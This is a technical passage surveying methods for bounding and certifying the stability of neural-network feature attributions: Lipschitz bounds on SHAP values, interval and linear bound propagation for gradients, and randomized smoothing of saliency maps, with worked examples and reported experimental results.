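$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})} ,$$

where the two $\lambda$s are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse of $\Sigma$. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, this becomes $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. The middle column below gives the resulting constant for a model with $L = 1$ and $B = 1$:

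| Correlation | $L + 2BM$ | $L\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 4.08 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 10.97 | 1.41 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.41 |

The right-hand column comes from a simpler argument that works for this Gaussian case. When $x_2$ moves by $t$, the distribution of replacements for $x_1$ shifts by $\rho t$ and keeps its shape. The model's input therefore moves by $t\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}$, and its output changes by at most $L$ times that.

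The infinite value at $\rho = 1$ seems to come from the choice of total variation distance, rather than from a loose inequality in the derivation of $M$, as Lin and colleagues suggest. At $\rho = 1$, $x_2$ determines $x_1$ exactly, so two different values of $x_2$ always produce different replacements. Their total variation distance is 1 however close they are, so no finite $M$ exists. This makes the bound loose because a smooth model gives nearly the same output for two nearby replacements.

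When $M$ is infinite, small changes to the input sometimes do make SHAP values jump. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, the replacements jumped to values that may be far away, and the SHAP values jumped too.

Conditional removal does better when the model changes and the input stays the same. Lin and colleagues prove that the SHAP values of two models $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest difference between the models' outputs. The removal method determines which inputs count:

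| Removal method | Lipschitz constant for each coalition | Inputs on which the two models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $L$ | All possible inputs |
| Marginal | $L$ | All possible inputs |
| Conditional | $L + 2BM$ | Only inputs that the data distribution can produce |

In one experiment, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. One logistic regression has weights $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and the other $(0, 5, 3, 1)$, so they make the same prediction on every realistic input. With conditional removal, their SHAP values are almost identical. With baseline or marginal removal, they can differ greatly, because the first model ignores $x_2$ and the second ignores $x_1$. Someone who wants to know which feature the model's formula uses would call that difference correct, but someone worried about a manipulated model would prefer conditional removal, because changes to the model's output on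 unrealistic inputs cannot affect the resulting SHAP values.

### Why gradients need a stronger condition

The theorem requires that the model's output changes slowly. A similar guarantee for gradient attributions requires that the gradient changes slowly, which is a condition on the second derivative. A ReLU network can meet the first requirement and fail the second, as the two-feature network does. Its slope never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = \sqrt{2}$, but its gradient jumps at the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

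If softplus replaces ReLU in the two-feature network, $L$ and the bound on the SHAP values stay the same for every $\beta$, because the slope of softplus never exceeds 1. But the bound on the change in the gradient is $\beta/2$ per unit of distance, so it rises from 5 at $\beta = 10$ to 500 at $\beta = 1{,}000$.

Neither condition implies the other. The linear model $f(x) = 1000x$ has a constant gradient, but its SHAP value changes by 10 when $x$ changes by 0.01. Decision trees and random forests fail both conditions. They have no finite $L$, so the theorem does not bound jumps like the one in the small decision tree of the previous section.

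### The bound in the two-feature example

The points $A = (0.49, 0.49)$ and $B = (0.51, 0.51)$ are $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$ apart. With $d = 2$ and $L = \sqrt{2}$, the theorem allows the SHAP vector to move by

$$2\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.028 \approx 0.113 .$$

It actually moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.01, 0.01)$, a distance of about 0.014. The bound is therefore eight times too large, and three separate factors of two account for this:

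- The Lipschitz constant allows the output to change by 0.04, but it changes by only 0.02, because the function is flat for half the way.
- The proof allows the output without a feature to fall while the output with it rises. Here the output without the feature does not change.
- The proof assumes that every coalition contributes the largest possible change. Here only the full coalition changes, and it has a weight of one half.

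The factor $\sqrt{d}$ adds no slack in this case, because both scores change equally.

A better proof could remove part of the excess. Lin and colleagues give a second inequality, which multiplies the Euclidean length of the vector of all $2^d$ output changes by $\sqrt{2/d}$. It lowers the bound in the example to 0.08, but it helps only with six features or fewer, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. With eleven features, its factor is about 19, compared with 6.6 for the theorem.

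*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a general Lipschitz bound on explanations cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a one-dimensional example attains it. SHAP has additional structure that a proof can use. With one feature and a fixed baseline, the SHAP value is $f(x) - f(b)$ and can change by at most $L\,\|x - x'\|$, half the general bound.

### Experiments with random perturbations

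Lin and colleagues compared the bound with observed changes for a logistic regression on four synthetic Gaussian features. For each of 50 test inputs, they measured how the SHAP values changed under 50 random perturbations at each of 50 lengths between 0 and 2. All the changes stayed below the bound. The largest changes grew in proportion to $L$ when they rescaled the model's weights. These changes were larger with conditional removal than with the other two methods, and increased with the correlation between the first two features.

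Much of the range of perturbation lengths in this experiment is too large for the theorem to be useful. When a model outputs probabilities, each SHAP value lies between −1 and 1, so the SHAP vector cannot move by more than $2\sqrt{d}$. The theorem's bound is lower than this only if $L\,\|x - x'\|$ is below 1. The weights that generated the labels were $(5, 0, 3, 1)$, and a logistic regression with these weights has $L = \sqrt{35}/4 \approx 1.48$. For that model, the bound no longer improves on $2\sqrt{d}$ once the perturbation length reaches 0.68.

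For neural networks, Lin and colleagues tested a practical consequence of the theorem. Weight decay lowers an upper bound on $L$, so it should also make SHAP values more stable. They trained each type of network with several strengths of weight decay:

| Data | Network | Features for SHAP | Calculation of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 4,898 white wines | Fully connected, three hidden layers | 11 measurements | All 2,048 coalitions |
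| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | Patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 10,000 random coalitions |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 10,000 random coalitions |
| Imagenette | ResNet-50 | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 20,000 random coalitions |

On the wine and digit data, stronger weight decay reduced the average change in the SHAP values at every perturbation length. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette showed similar trends. The wine result held for all three removal methods, while the image experiments used only baseline removal. Strong weight decay could lower accuracy on Imagenette, but accuracy hardly changed on the other three datasets.

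Weight decay could reduce the Euclidean change just by making all the scores smaller, so Lin and colleagues also compared the attributions on the wine and digit data using Pearson and Spearman correlations, which ignore overall scale. They found the same pattern, so weight decay seems to make the explanations themselves more stable. It also made gradient maps more stable in the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, which makes sense because small weights limit both the slope and the curvature of a network.

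The experiments do not show how close the bound is to the true worst case, because they used only random perturbations. Huang and colleagues found much larger changes with a deliberate search than with random sampling. The network experiments measure average changes, so they support weight decay as a remedy but give no guarantee for any particular explanation.

### Why the bound is loose for real networks

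Lin and colleagues call their bounds "in many cases overly conservative", and attribute this mainly to their use of global properties. The constant $L$ has to hold for every pair of inputs, including inputs unlike anything in the data. The exact constant is also computationally hard to find for a real network, so researchers use upper bounds instead, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

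The usual upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes this product as easy to compute but typically loose. The product allows for the worst case, in which the vector each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the earlier network, two neurons both compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the output subtracts one from the other, so the output and its SHAP values are always 0. The spectral norms are 2 and $\sqrt{2}$, however, so their product is about 2.83, and the theorem allows the SHAP values to move up to 8 times as far as the input.

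The excess multiplies with depth. If the product overstates the stretch by a factor of 2 at each of 20 layers, the final bound is about a million times too large. In an extreme case, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict internet text while keeping a known Lipschitz bound. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy. Matching the 39.4% of an unconstrained model required a bound of $10^{264}$. The largest internal activation of the model with this bound was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it operates far from the worst case.

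In smaller networks, training can reduce the bound with little loss of accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks that both classify about 45% of images correctly. One has a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8 and the other 15.2, so the theorem's limit on how far SHAP values can move is about 500 times smaller for the second network. The true worst case may differ by much less, because the larger bound could be looser. An accuracy of 45% is also far below what good CIFAR-10 networks achieve.

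Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues point out that standard self-attention, the central component of transformers, is not globally Lipschitz, so the theorem could apply to an ordinary transformer only on a bounded region of inputs. Lin and colleagues nonetheless call their Lipschitz assumption mild and expect it to hold for most deep learning architectures.

### Probabilistic and local versions

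*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* replaces the global constant with one that only has to hold with some probability. Suppose that, for two random inputs at most $r$ apart, the output changes by at most $L$ times their distance with probability $1 - \alpha$. The paper concludes that the SHAP vector then changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times the distance with probability $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$. The derivation is the same as Lin and colleagues', except that it always replaces removed features with zeros.

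The weak point is the relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. SHAP evaluates the model on inputs with some features set to zero, and a condition on ordinary inputs does not constrain the model's behaviour on these. The paper assumes that the data distribution also covers such inputs, and argues that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when they are very rare. But data with so few of these inputs provide almost no evidence of how the model behaves on them.

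A continuous version of the small decision tree makes the gap visible. Let $r(x_2)$ rise steeply from 0 to 1 as $x_2$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51, and let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max\bigl(\min(1, 2x_1),\ r(x_2)\bigr)$$

for inputs between 0 and 2. If $x_1$ is close to 1 throughout the data, the output is 1 for every data point, so $L = 0$ fits all of them with certainty. Yet with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the SHAP values change from $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 0.49)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $(1, 0.51)$. The steep part of the function lies at $x_1 = 0$, where only the coalitions reach it.

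In the same paper's experiments, the explanations of nearby inputs became more similar when the Lipschitz constant of a four-layer network was limited during training, which agrees with the paper's general conclusion. The paper also compares the predicted share of stable pairs with the observed share, averaged over a range of thresholds. On seven datasets and four types of model, the observed share for SHAP exceeded the prediction by 0.04 to 0.76. With a gap of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction provides little information, and the paper acknowledges that a tighter bound should be possible.

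Lin and colleagues suggest local versions of their bound as the next step. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) likewise criticizes other attribution certificates for using a global constant to make claims about small local changes. Better tools for local constants now exist, such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which tightens the Lipschitz bound by following a region of inputs through the network and finding how steep each activation function can be within that region. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, exact local constants are still available only for small networks, and a popular estimate based on sampled gradients is tighter but is not a proven bound.

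To certify SHAP values, each of these tools must cover not only the neighbourhood of $x$ but also the neighbourhoods of all the inputs that SHAP creates by removing features. In the example above, the local constant around $(1, 0.5)$ is 0, but the SHAP values still move. One option is to use a single region that contains both the perturbation set and the baseline, but that region can be so large that the constant is hardly better than the global one. The other is to calculate a separate constant for each coalition, which keeps the regions small but requires up to $2^d$ calculations.

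Günther and colleagues take a more modest approach and check stability directly, by displaying the SHAP values of a heart-disease patient next to those of the 50 most similar patients in the dataset. In one example, the SHAP value of age is positive for some patients and negative for others of nearly the same age, so a doctor should not generalise from a single score. They also prove that SHAP values carry information about the model when they come with a region in which they vary little enough. Checking 50 patients cannot establish this for a whole region, because the SHAP values could still change sharply at points between those patients.

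## Certifying gradients with interval arithmetic

Lin and colleagues' theorem limits how far SHAP values can move, but it does not limit the gradient, which can jump even where a model's output changes slowly. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) bound the gradient directly for a given network, input and perturbation set by extending interval bound propagation from computing the network's output to computing its gradient. As far as they know, this was the first formal certification of explanation robustness for general neural networks.

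### A box around every reachable gradient

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass works out the input $z$ of every neuron, layer by layer. The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule, multiplying at each layer by the slope of the activation function and by the weights. The interval version replaces every number in both passes with a lower and an upper limit:

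1. Enclose the perturbation set in a box. If each feature may change by up to $\varepsilon$, feature $i$ ranges over $[x_i - \varepsilon,\ x_i + \varepsilon]$.
2. Pass the box forward and record the limits $[l, u]$ on each neuron's input $z$.
3. Convert these into limits on each neuron's slope. For ReLU, the slope is exactly 1 if $l > 0$ and exactly 0 if $u < 0$. If the sign of $z$ is undecided, the slope lies in $[0, 1]$.
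4. Pass the slopes backward. At each layer, multiply the limits on the slope by the limits on the gradient so far, keep the smallest and largest of the four possible products, and apply the weights.

The result is an interval $[v_i^L, v_i^U]$ for each entry of the gradient. Together these intervals form a second box, which contains the gradient at every input in the perturbation set.

The two-feature network $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has one neuron, whose input is $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Around $(0.9, 0.9)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both features lie in $[0.89, 0.91]$, so $z$ lies in $[0.78, 0.82]$. Because $z$ is positive, the slope is 1 and the gradient is exactly $(1, 1)$ for every allowed input. The same holds for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.4, the value at which the box reaches the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

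Around $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the same $\varepsilon$, $z$ lies in $[-0.02, 0.02]$, so the slope and both entries of the gradient lie in $[0, 1]$. The gradient entries of this network lie in that range for every input, so the box certifies nothing. A smaller $\varepsilon$ does not help, because the input box still contains points on both sides of the line. No other method could prove the gradient stable here either, because it jumps from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ across the line.

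### From the box to a certificate

Checking the worst gradient in the box is enough to rule out an attack. Wicker and colleagues mainly use mean squared error to measure the distance between two gradients, and they consider two kinds of attack.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a gradient within a distance $\tau$ of a chosen target $t$. The verifier finds the point in the box closest to $t$, one entry at a time: it takes $t_i$ itself if $t_i$ lies in the interval, and otherwise the nearer end. The attack is impossible if

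$$\min_{v' \in \text{box}}\ \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^d (v'_i - t_i)^2 > \tau .$$

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to move the gradient more than $\tau$ away from the original gradient $v$. For each component $i$, the verifier takes the interval endpoint further from $v_i$. If the corner of the box formed by these endpoints is within $\tau$ of $v$, no such attack exists.

Each entry contributes separately to the mean squared error, so both searches find the exact worst point in the box. Cosine similarity is harder because the vector's length depends on all the entries together. Wicker and colleagues bound its numerator and denominator separately, which loosens the bound because the two worst cases may belong to different gradients.

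These certificates cover every input in the perturbation set, whether or not it keeps its label. They provide a guarantee about an already computed attribution, whereas *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) derives the explanation from the verification.

A gradient box can also certify integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from the baseline. In the two-feature network, take the inputs within 0.01 of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and divide the path from $(0, 0)$ into 100 equal pieces. On the first 98 pieces, $x_1 + x_2$ is at most $0.98 \times 1.02 = 0.9996$, so the slope is 0. On the last two, the slope lies in $[0, 1]$. The average slope is therefore at most 0.02, and each score lies between 0 and $0.51 \times 0.02 \approx 0.01$. This certificate is useful at a point where the gradient itself has no useful certificate, but it requires 100 boxes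 instead of one. Bhusal and colleagues use a more direct method for a single neuron with a smooth activation function. They bound the change in $x - b$ and the change in the average slope separately, and add the two.

### Why the method is sound but incomplete

The method is sound because each step keeps every possible value inside its limits. It is incomplete because the limits do not record which values occur together. The network $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which has a kink near $(1, 0.99)$, shows the effect. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the first neuron's input lies in $[1.95, 2.03]$, so its slope is 1. The second neuron's input lies in $[-0.03, 0.05]$, so its slope $s$ is undecided. The backward pass gives

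$$\nabla g = (1, 1) + s\,(1, -1), \qquad s \in [0, 1],$$

and hence the box $[1, 2] \times [0, 1]$. The only gradients that occur on either side of the kink are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, but the box also contains $(1, 0)$, which would require $s$ to be 0 in the first entry and 1 in the second. If an attacker's target is $(1, 0)$, the method cannot rule out success, although both real gradients have a mean squared error of 0.5 from that target.

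Loose bounds on $z$ from the forward pass make this worse because they leave more neurons undecided, and each of these adds an interval $[0, 1]$ to the backward pass. In a deep network, these intervals multiply from layer to layer and can produce a very wide box even if the true gradient hardly changes.

Interval arithmetic is fast because an interval can be stored as a midpoint and a radius, and a layer with fixed weights $W$ turns midpoint $m$ and radius $r$ into $Wm$ and $|W|r$. This takes two matrix products per layer in both the forward and backward passes, which explains why Wicker and colleagues put the total computation at about four ordinary forward passes. By contrast, *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) estimates that computing linear bounds for all layers takes a number of network evaluations proportional to the number of inputs,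 which is 784 for a small greyscale image.

The same calculation works when an attacker changes the weights instead of the input. Wicker and colleagues let each weight vary by up to a fraction $\gamma$ of its size. In the two-feature network at $(0.9, 0.9)$, $\gamma = 0.025$ gives weights in $[0.975, 1.025]$. The neuron stays active, so both entries of the gradient lie in the same interval.

The weights and the values they multiply are now both intervals, so Wicker and colleagues use a formula that adds up the contributions of both radii. They describe it as exact except when one interval is centred on zero and the other is not. The bound is sound but looser than they suggest. For two factors that both lie in $[1, 3]$, the formula gives $[-1, 9]$, whereas the true range is $[1, 9]$.

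### The width of the box as a training penalty

A network with narrow gradient boxes is easier to certify, so Wicker and colleagues add the total width to the training loss:

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^d \bigl(v_i^U - v_i^L\bigr).$$

The width of the box is an upper bound on the worst case, unlike the penalty in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. If training reduces the width to a small value for some image, that value is a certificate for the image.

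If the total width were zero, the gradient would be constant throughout the perturbation set, so the loss would be linear there. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards local linearity. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Wicker and colleagues increased the penalty's settings until the curved boundary between the classes became a straight line. A more linear network may not have more faithful attributions.

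The penalty has a limitation when the attribution is the gradient of a ReLU network's class score. In the two-feature network, the width of each entry is the size of its weight when the neuron is undecided, and 0 otherwise. Training can reduce the width by shrinking the weights, but shifting the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ slightly does not change the width, so the penalty does not push the line away from the data. An older method that penalises large gradients at noisy copies of the training inputs gave the second-best certificates in comparisons on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. This suggests that shrinking the gradient accounts for part of the penalty's benefit.

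Bounding the gradient also helps certify predictions. If the $i$-th entry of a class score's gradient has absolute value at most $u_i$ throughout the perturbation set, for every $i$, the score cannot change by more than $\varepsilon \sum_i u_i$. In the digit experiments, networks trained with the penalty had much better certified prediction robustness.

### Results on tabular data, digits and medical images

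On six datasets, Wicker and colleagues measured the share of inputs that withstood Dombrowski and colleagues' attack and the share that their own method could certify.

| Dataset | Goal of the targeted attack | Accuracy lost through certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Put gender among the top five features | None |
| German Credit | Put gender among the top five features | None |
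| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Highlight a corner of the image | About 2% for each 0.01 of $\varepsilon$ used in training |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | Highlight a corner of the image | About 5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | Highlight a corner of the image | About 3% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | Highlight a corner of the image | About 20% |

On the two financial datasets, the attacker is assumed to be a customer who changes their details slightly so that the model appears to rely on gender. A gradient box rules this out if at least five other features always have larger gradients than gender. On Adult, the attack succeeded against ordinary networks and those trained with the older gradient penalty. Networks for German Credit were harder to fool, however they were trained. On both datasets, only training with the interval penalty produced certificates.

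In a separate test, Wicker and colleagues deliberately biased models by changing some training labels to favour the majority group. They then measured the share of the total gradient that came from a sensitive feature such as gender. This share revealed the bias much more clearly in networks trained with the penalty. They recommend the method as a supplement to a full fairness evaluation.

For the image datasets, each of the twenty targets was a map with ones in a 5-by-5 patch near a corner and zeros elsewhere. Wicker and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau = 0.04$ by visual inspection. This threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how the maps are scaled. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit, a gradient of all zeros is $25/784 \approx 0.032$ from the target, so it would count as a successful attack even though it highlights no pixels.

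The strongest result is for a small fully connected network on MNIST. The certificate holds even for $\varepsilon = 1$, which covers every possible image because pixel values run from 0 to 1. No input can therefore make this network's gradient match one of the corner targets. A likely reason is that the corners of MNIST images are almost always black. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so training can shrink the corner weights without losing useful information. A convolutional network cannot do this because it shares its weights across the image.

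The untargeted results on MNIST are less informative. Wicker and colleagues compare the size of the worst-case gradient with that of the original, and treat a ratio of 2 as the threshold for a successful attack. The map can therefore change greatly without the attack counting as successful. For example, if the original gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the box is $[0, 1] \times [0, 1]$, the furthest gradient in the box is $(0, 1)$, which has the same length as the original but attributes everything to the other feature.

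On the medical images, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.01 in training and 0.025 in testing. Certified training produced substantial certificates against changes to both inputs and weights. On BloodMNIST, for example, it raised the share of inputs with certified explanations from 0% to 73%. The drawback there was large, though Wicker and colleagues suggest that better training settings could reduce it.

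### When attacks fail but certification fails too

The normally trained network for PneumoniaMNIST withstood most attacks, but the interval method could not certify its explanations. The true share of robust explanations lies between the certified share and the share that withstood the attack, so the experiment barely narrows it down for this network. The attack may have missed harmful perturbations, or the box may be much wider than the real range of gradients.

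The measured widths suggest that the box is at least partly the cause. On PneumoniaMNIST, the average width of a gradient interval over 100 test images was 10.199 for a normally trained network and 0.026 for one trained with the interval method of Gowal and colleagues, which aims only to keep predictions stable. Wicker and colleagues report that their own penalty narrowed the intervals by roughly another factor of 100. Training with interval bounds can reduce slack in the bounds as well as real variation in the gradient, so the almost 400-fold difference between the first two networks does not mean that the second network's gradients are 400 times as stable.

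Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, provide a more direct comparison between training against attacks and training with certificates. Their aim is to stop networks from relying on shortcuts, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. Someone marks the irrelevant features of each training example, and the training penalises the largest gradient that these features can have when they change. One version finds this maximum by an attack, and another bounds it with the interval method. The table gives the average width of the certified gradient intervals for the irrelevant features:

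| Dataset | Normal training | Training with attacks | Training with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (digits with an added shortcut) | 500 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Decoy DERM (skin images with an added shortcut) | 6,700 | 3,500 | 1.3 |
| Plant (photographs of plants) | 4,000 | 1,800 | 89 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

On the skin images with an added shortcut, training with attacks halved the interval width, while training with interval bounds reduced it by a factor of about 5,000. On ISIC, however, training with interval bounds produced wider intervals than normal training. Ghitu and colleagues describe the ISIC annotations as noisy and incomplete.

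They interpret the extreme values for ordinary networks as a sign that an imperceptible change to the input can drastically alter the attribution. The widths alone do not show this, because they are only upper limits on how much the attribution can change.

In this setting, certified training did not reduce accuracy. On the group of test examples where each network did worst, the version with interval bounds was more accurate than the version with attacks for all four datasets (94.7% versus 89.5% on Decoy MNIST, for example). The penalty restricts only the features that the network should ignore, whereas Wicker and colleagues' penalty restricts every feature.

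### Tighter bounds on the gradient

Linear bound propagation can recover some of the dependencies that intervals lose. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, treat the backward pass as a second network attached to the first. The second network outputs the Jacobian, the matrix with one gradient for each output of the original network, so linear bounds apply to it as they would to any other output.

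The difficult step is the product $s\,g$, where $s \in [0, 1]$ is the slope of an undecided neuron and $g$ is the gradient so far. Suppose $g$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic allows the product to be anywhere in that range, a gap of 3. But for any particular $g$, the product must lie between 0 and $g$. Shi and colleagues enclose these possibilities between two lines:

$$0.5g - 0.75\ \le\ s\,g\ \le\ 0.5g + 0.75 .$$

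The gap is now only 1.5, and the limits still depend on $g$, so terms can cancel in earlier layers. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter.

They use the method to bound the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries for any output, over a small neighbourhood of each image. The table compares their results with the product of the layers' norms and with RecurJac, an earlier method that uses intervals when both $s$ and the sign of $g$ are undecided. The values are averages over 100 test images:

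| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

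The advantage over intervals grows with depth, but the bounds also grow. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, they sum to 1.05 million over 3,072 input values, an average of about 340 per value. Bounds this large are unlikely to certify anything useful about a saliency map.

Branch-and-bound tightens the results further. In the two-neuron example above, splitting the undecided neuron gives the gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ separately. Both are too far from the target $(1, 0)$, which proves that the attack is impossible, whereas the interval method could not rule it out. On the smallest MNIST network in the table, about 50 seconds of computation per image lowered the bound from 688 to 397. On the four-layer convolutional network, 60 seconds lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459, because there were far too many undecided neurons to split.

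On small tabular models, bounds of this kind can already certify the sign of an attribution. Shi and colleagues trained a network on the Adult dataset and let one feature at a time vary over its full range while the others stayed fixed. For 98 of 100 test examples, they proved that the score for a high income never falls as weekly working hours increase. They proved the same for age in 40 examples and for capital gains in 5. RecurJac certified 95, 32 and 0 examples for the same features. For the remaining examples, the sign may actually change or the bounds may be too loose.

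### Attempts to reach larger networks

General-purpose verifiers can now bound gradients without special code. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the gradient calculation to the network's steps and bounds the result like any other function. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the input box into smaller boxes and process tens of thousands of them in parallel on a GPU.

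Splitting the input works best for smooth activation functions, whose slopes vary less within a smaller box. With ReLU, a box that contains a kink has an undecided slope, however small the box is. The verifier can still certify boxes away from the kink, but it has to split neurons to make progress on the others.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the intervals in Wicker and colleagues' method with linear bounds. It uses the resulting method to prove that a controlled system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, stays within a safe region. Verifying a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds and 9,142 regions. A smaller network with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions, so the difficulty depends on the problem as well as the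 size of the network.

These control problems have few inputs, but for an image with 784 pixels, halving the range of each pixel just once would create $2^{784}$ boxes. A verifier could split only the pixels or neurons that matter most, but Shi and colleagues' results on MNIST show that this may achieve little within a minute. Training can also reduce the number of undecided neurons. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) does this with a penalty that pushes each undecided neuron towards being clearly active or inactive. The penalty was designed for certifying predictions, but the same neurons create the $[0, 1]$ intervals in the backward pass.

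Researchers have applied the original interval method to convolutional networks with over half a million parameters. Wicker and colleagues state that it does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, which are common types of layer, and that it does not scale to VGG-16, the network on which Dombrowski and colleagues demonstrated their main attack. Ghitu and colleagues trained models as large as ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, but for the film-review text and Salient ImageNet, a set of annotated photographs, they report results only for the versions based on sampling and attacks. A wide gap therefore remains between the networks whose gradient maps researchers have attacked and those whose maps they can certify with interval bounds.

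*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies twelve attribution methods by random sampling instead of propagating bounds through the network. These guarantees apply to a smoothed version of the attribution and can fail with a small probability, which is why Wicker and colleagues call them statistically sound.

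## Certifying averaged attributions by random sampling

Randomized smoothing replaces the attribution with an average or a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee comes from the known distribution of the noise, and the method only has to run the network, so it can handle networks far too large for interval arithmetic. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed the idea for predictions. Its smoothed classifier returns the class that a network predicts most often under Gaussian noise, and no perturbation within a calculable Euclidean distance can change that class. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz, Fritz and Schiele) extends the guarantee to individual pixels of a saliency map.

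### Why a small change cannot overturn a clear vote

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an input $x$ and compute the attribution map of the noisy input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that this map has a given property, such as ranking a certain pixel in the top 10%. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by $\delta$. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new distributions largely overlap, so $p$ changes gradually even where the map itself changes abruptly.

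Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, prove how gradually. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}\bigl(p(x+\delta)\bigr)\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}\bigl(p(x)\bigr) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose that $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half. The right-hand side is then greater than $\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, which is at least 0 as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ does not exceed

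$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

When $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is positive, $p$ is above one half, so "yes" remains the majority answer everywhere within the radius $R$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.674$ and $R \approx 0.17$.

The network with a kink, $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, illustrates the lemma. Near $(1, 0.7)$ its gradient is $(2, 0)$ where $x_1 > x_2$ and $(1, 1)$ where $x_1 < x_2$. A noisy copy votes yes if the first feature scores strictly higher than the second. The point $(1, 0.7)$ lies 0.212 from the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the share of yes votes is $\Phi(0.212/0.25) = 80\%$. An attacker who moves the point 0.17 straight towards the line lowers the share to 57%, which is still a majority. No other map can lose votes faster than one with a straight boundary like this.

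At 57%, however, the vote no longer passes the 75% threshold. The derivation therefore guarantees only that a yes cannot turn into a no. It may still turn into an abstention, so an attacker might be able to blank out certified pixels. Anani and colleagues state the stronger result that the output stays the same throughout the radius, but this does not follow from the derivation.

### A vote on every pixel

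The method for saliency maps has three steps:

1. Compute the attribution map, set the top $K$% of pixels to 1 ("important") and set the rest to 0.
2. Repeat this for $n$ copies of the image with fresh Gaussian noise.
3. For each pixel, certify the label that wins more than a share $\tau$ of the votes. If neither label does, abstain.
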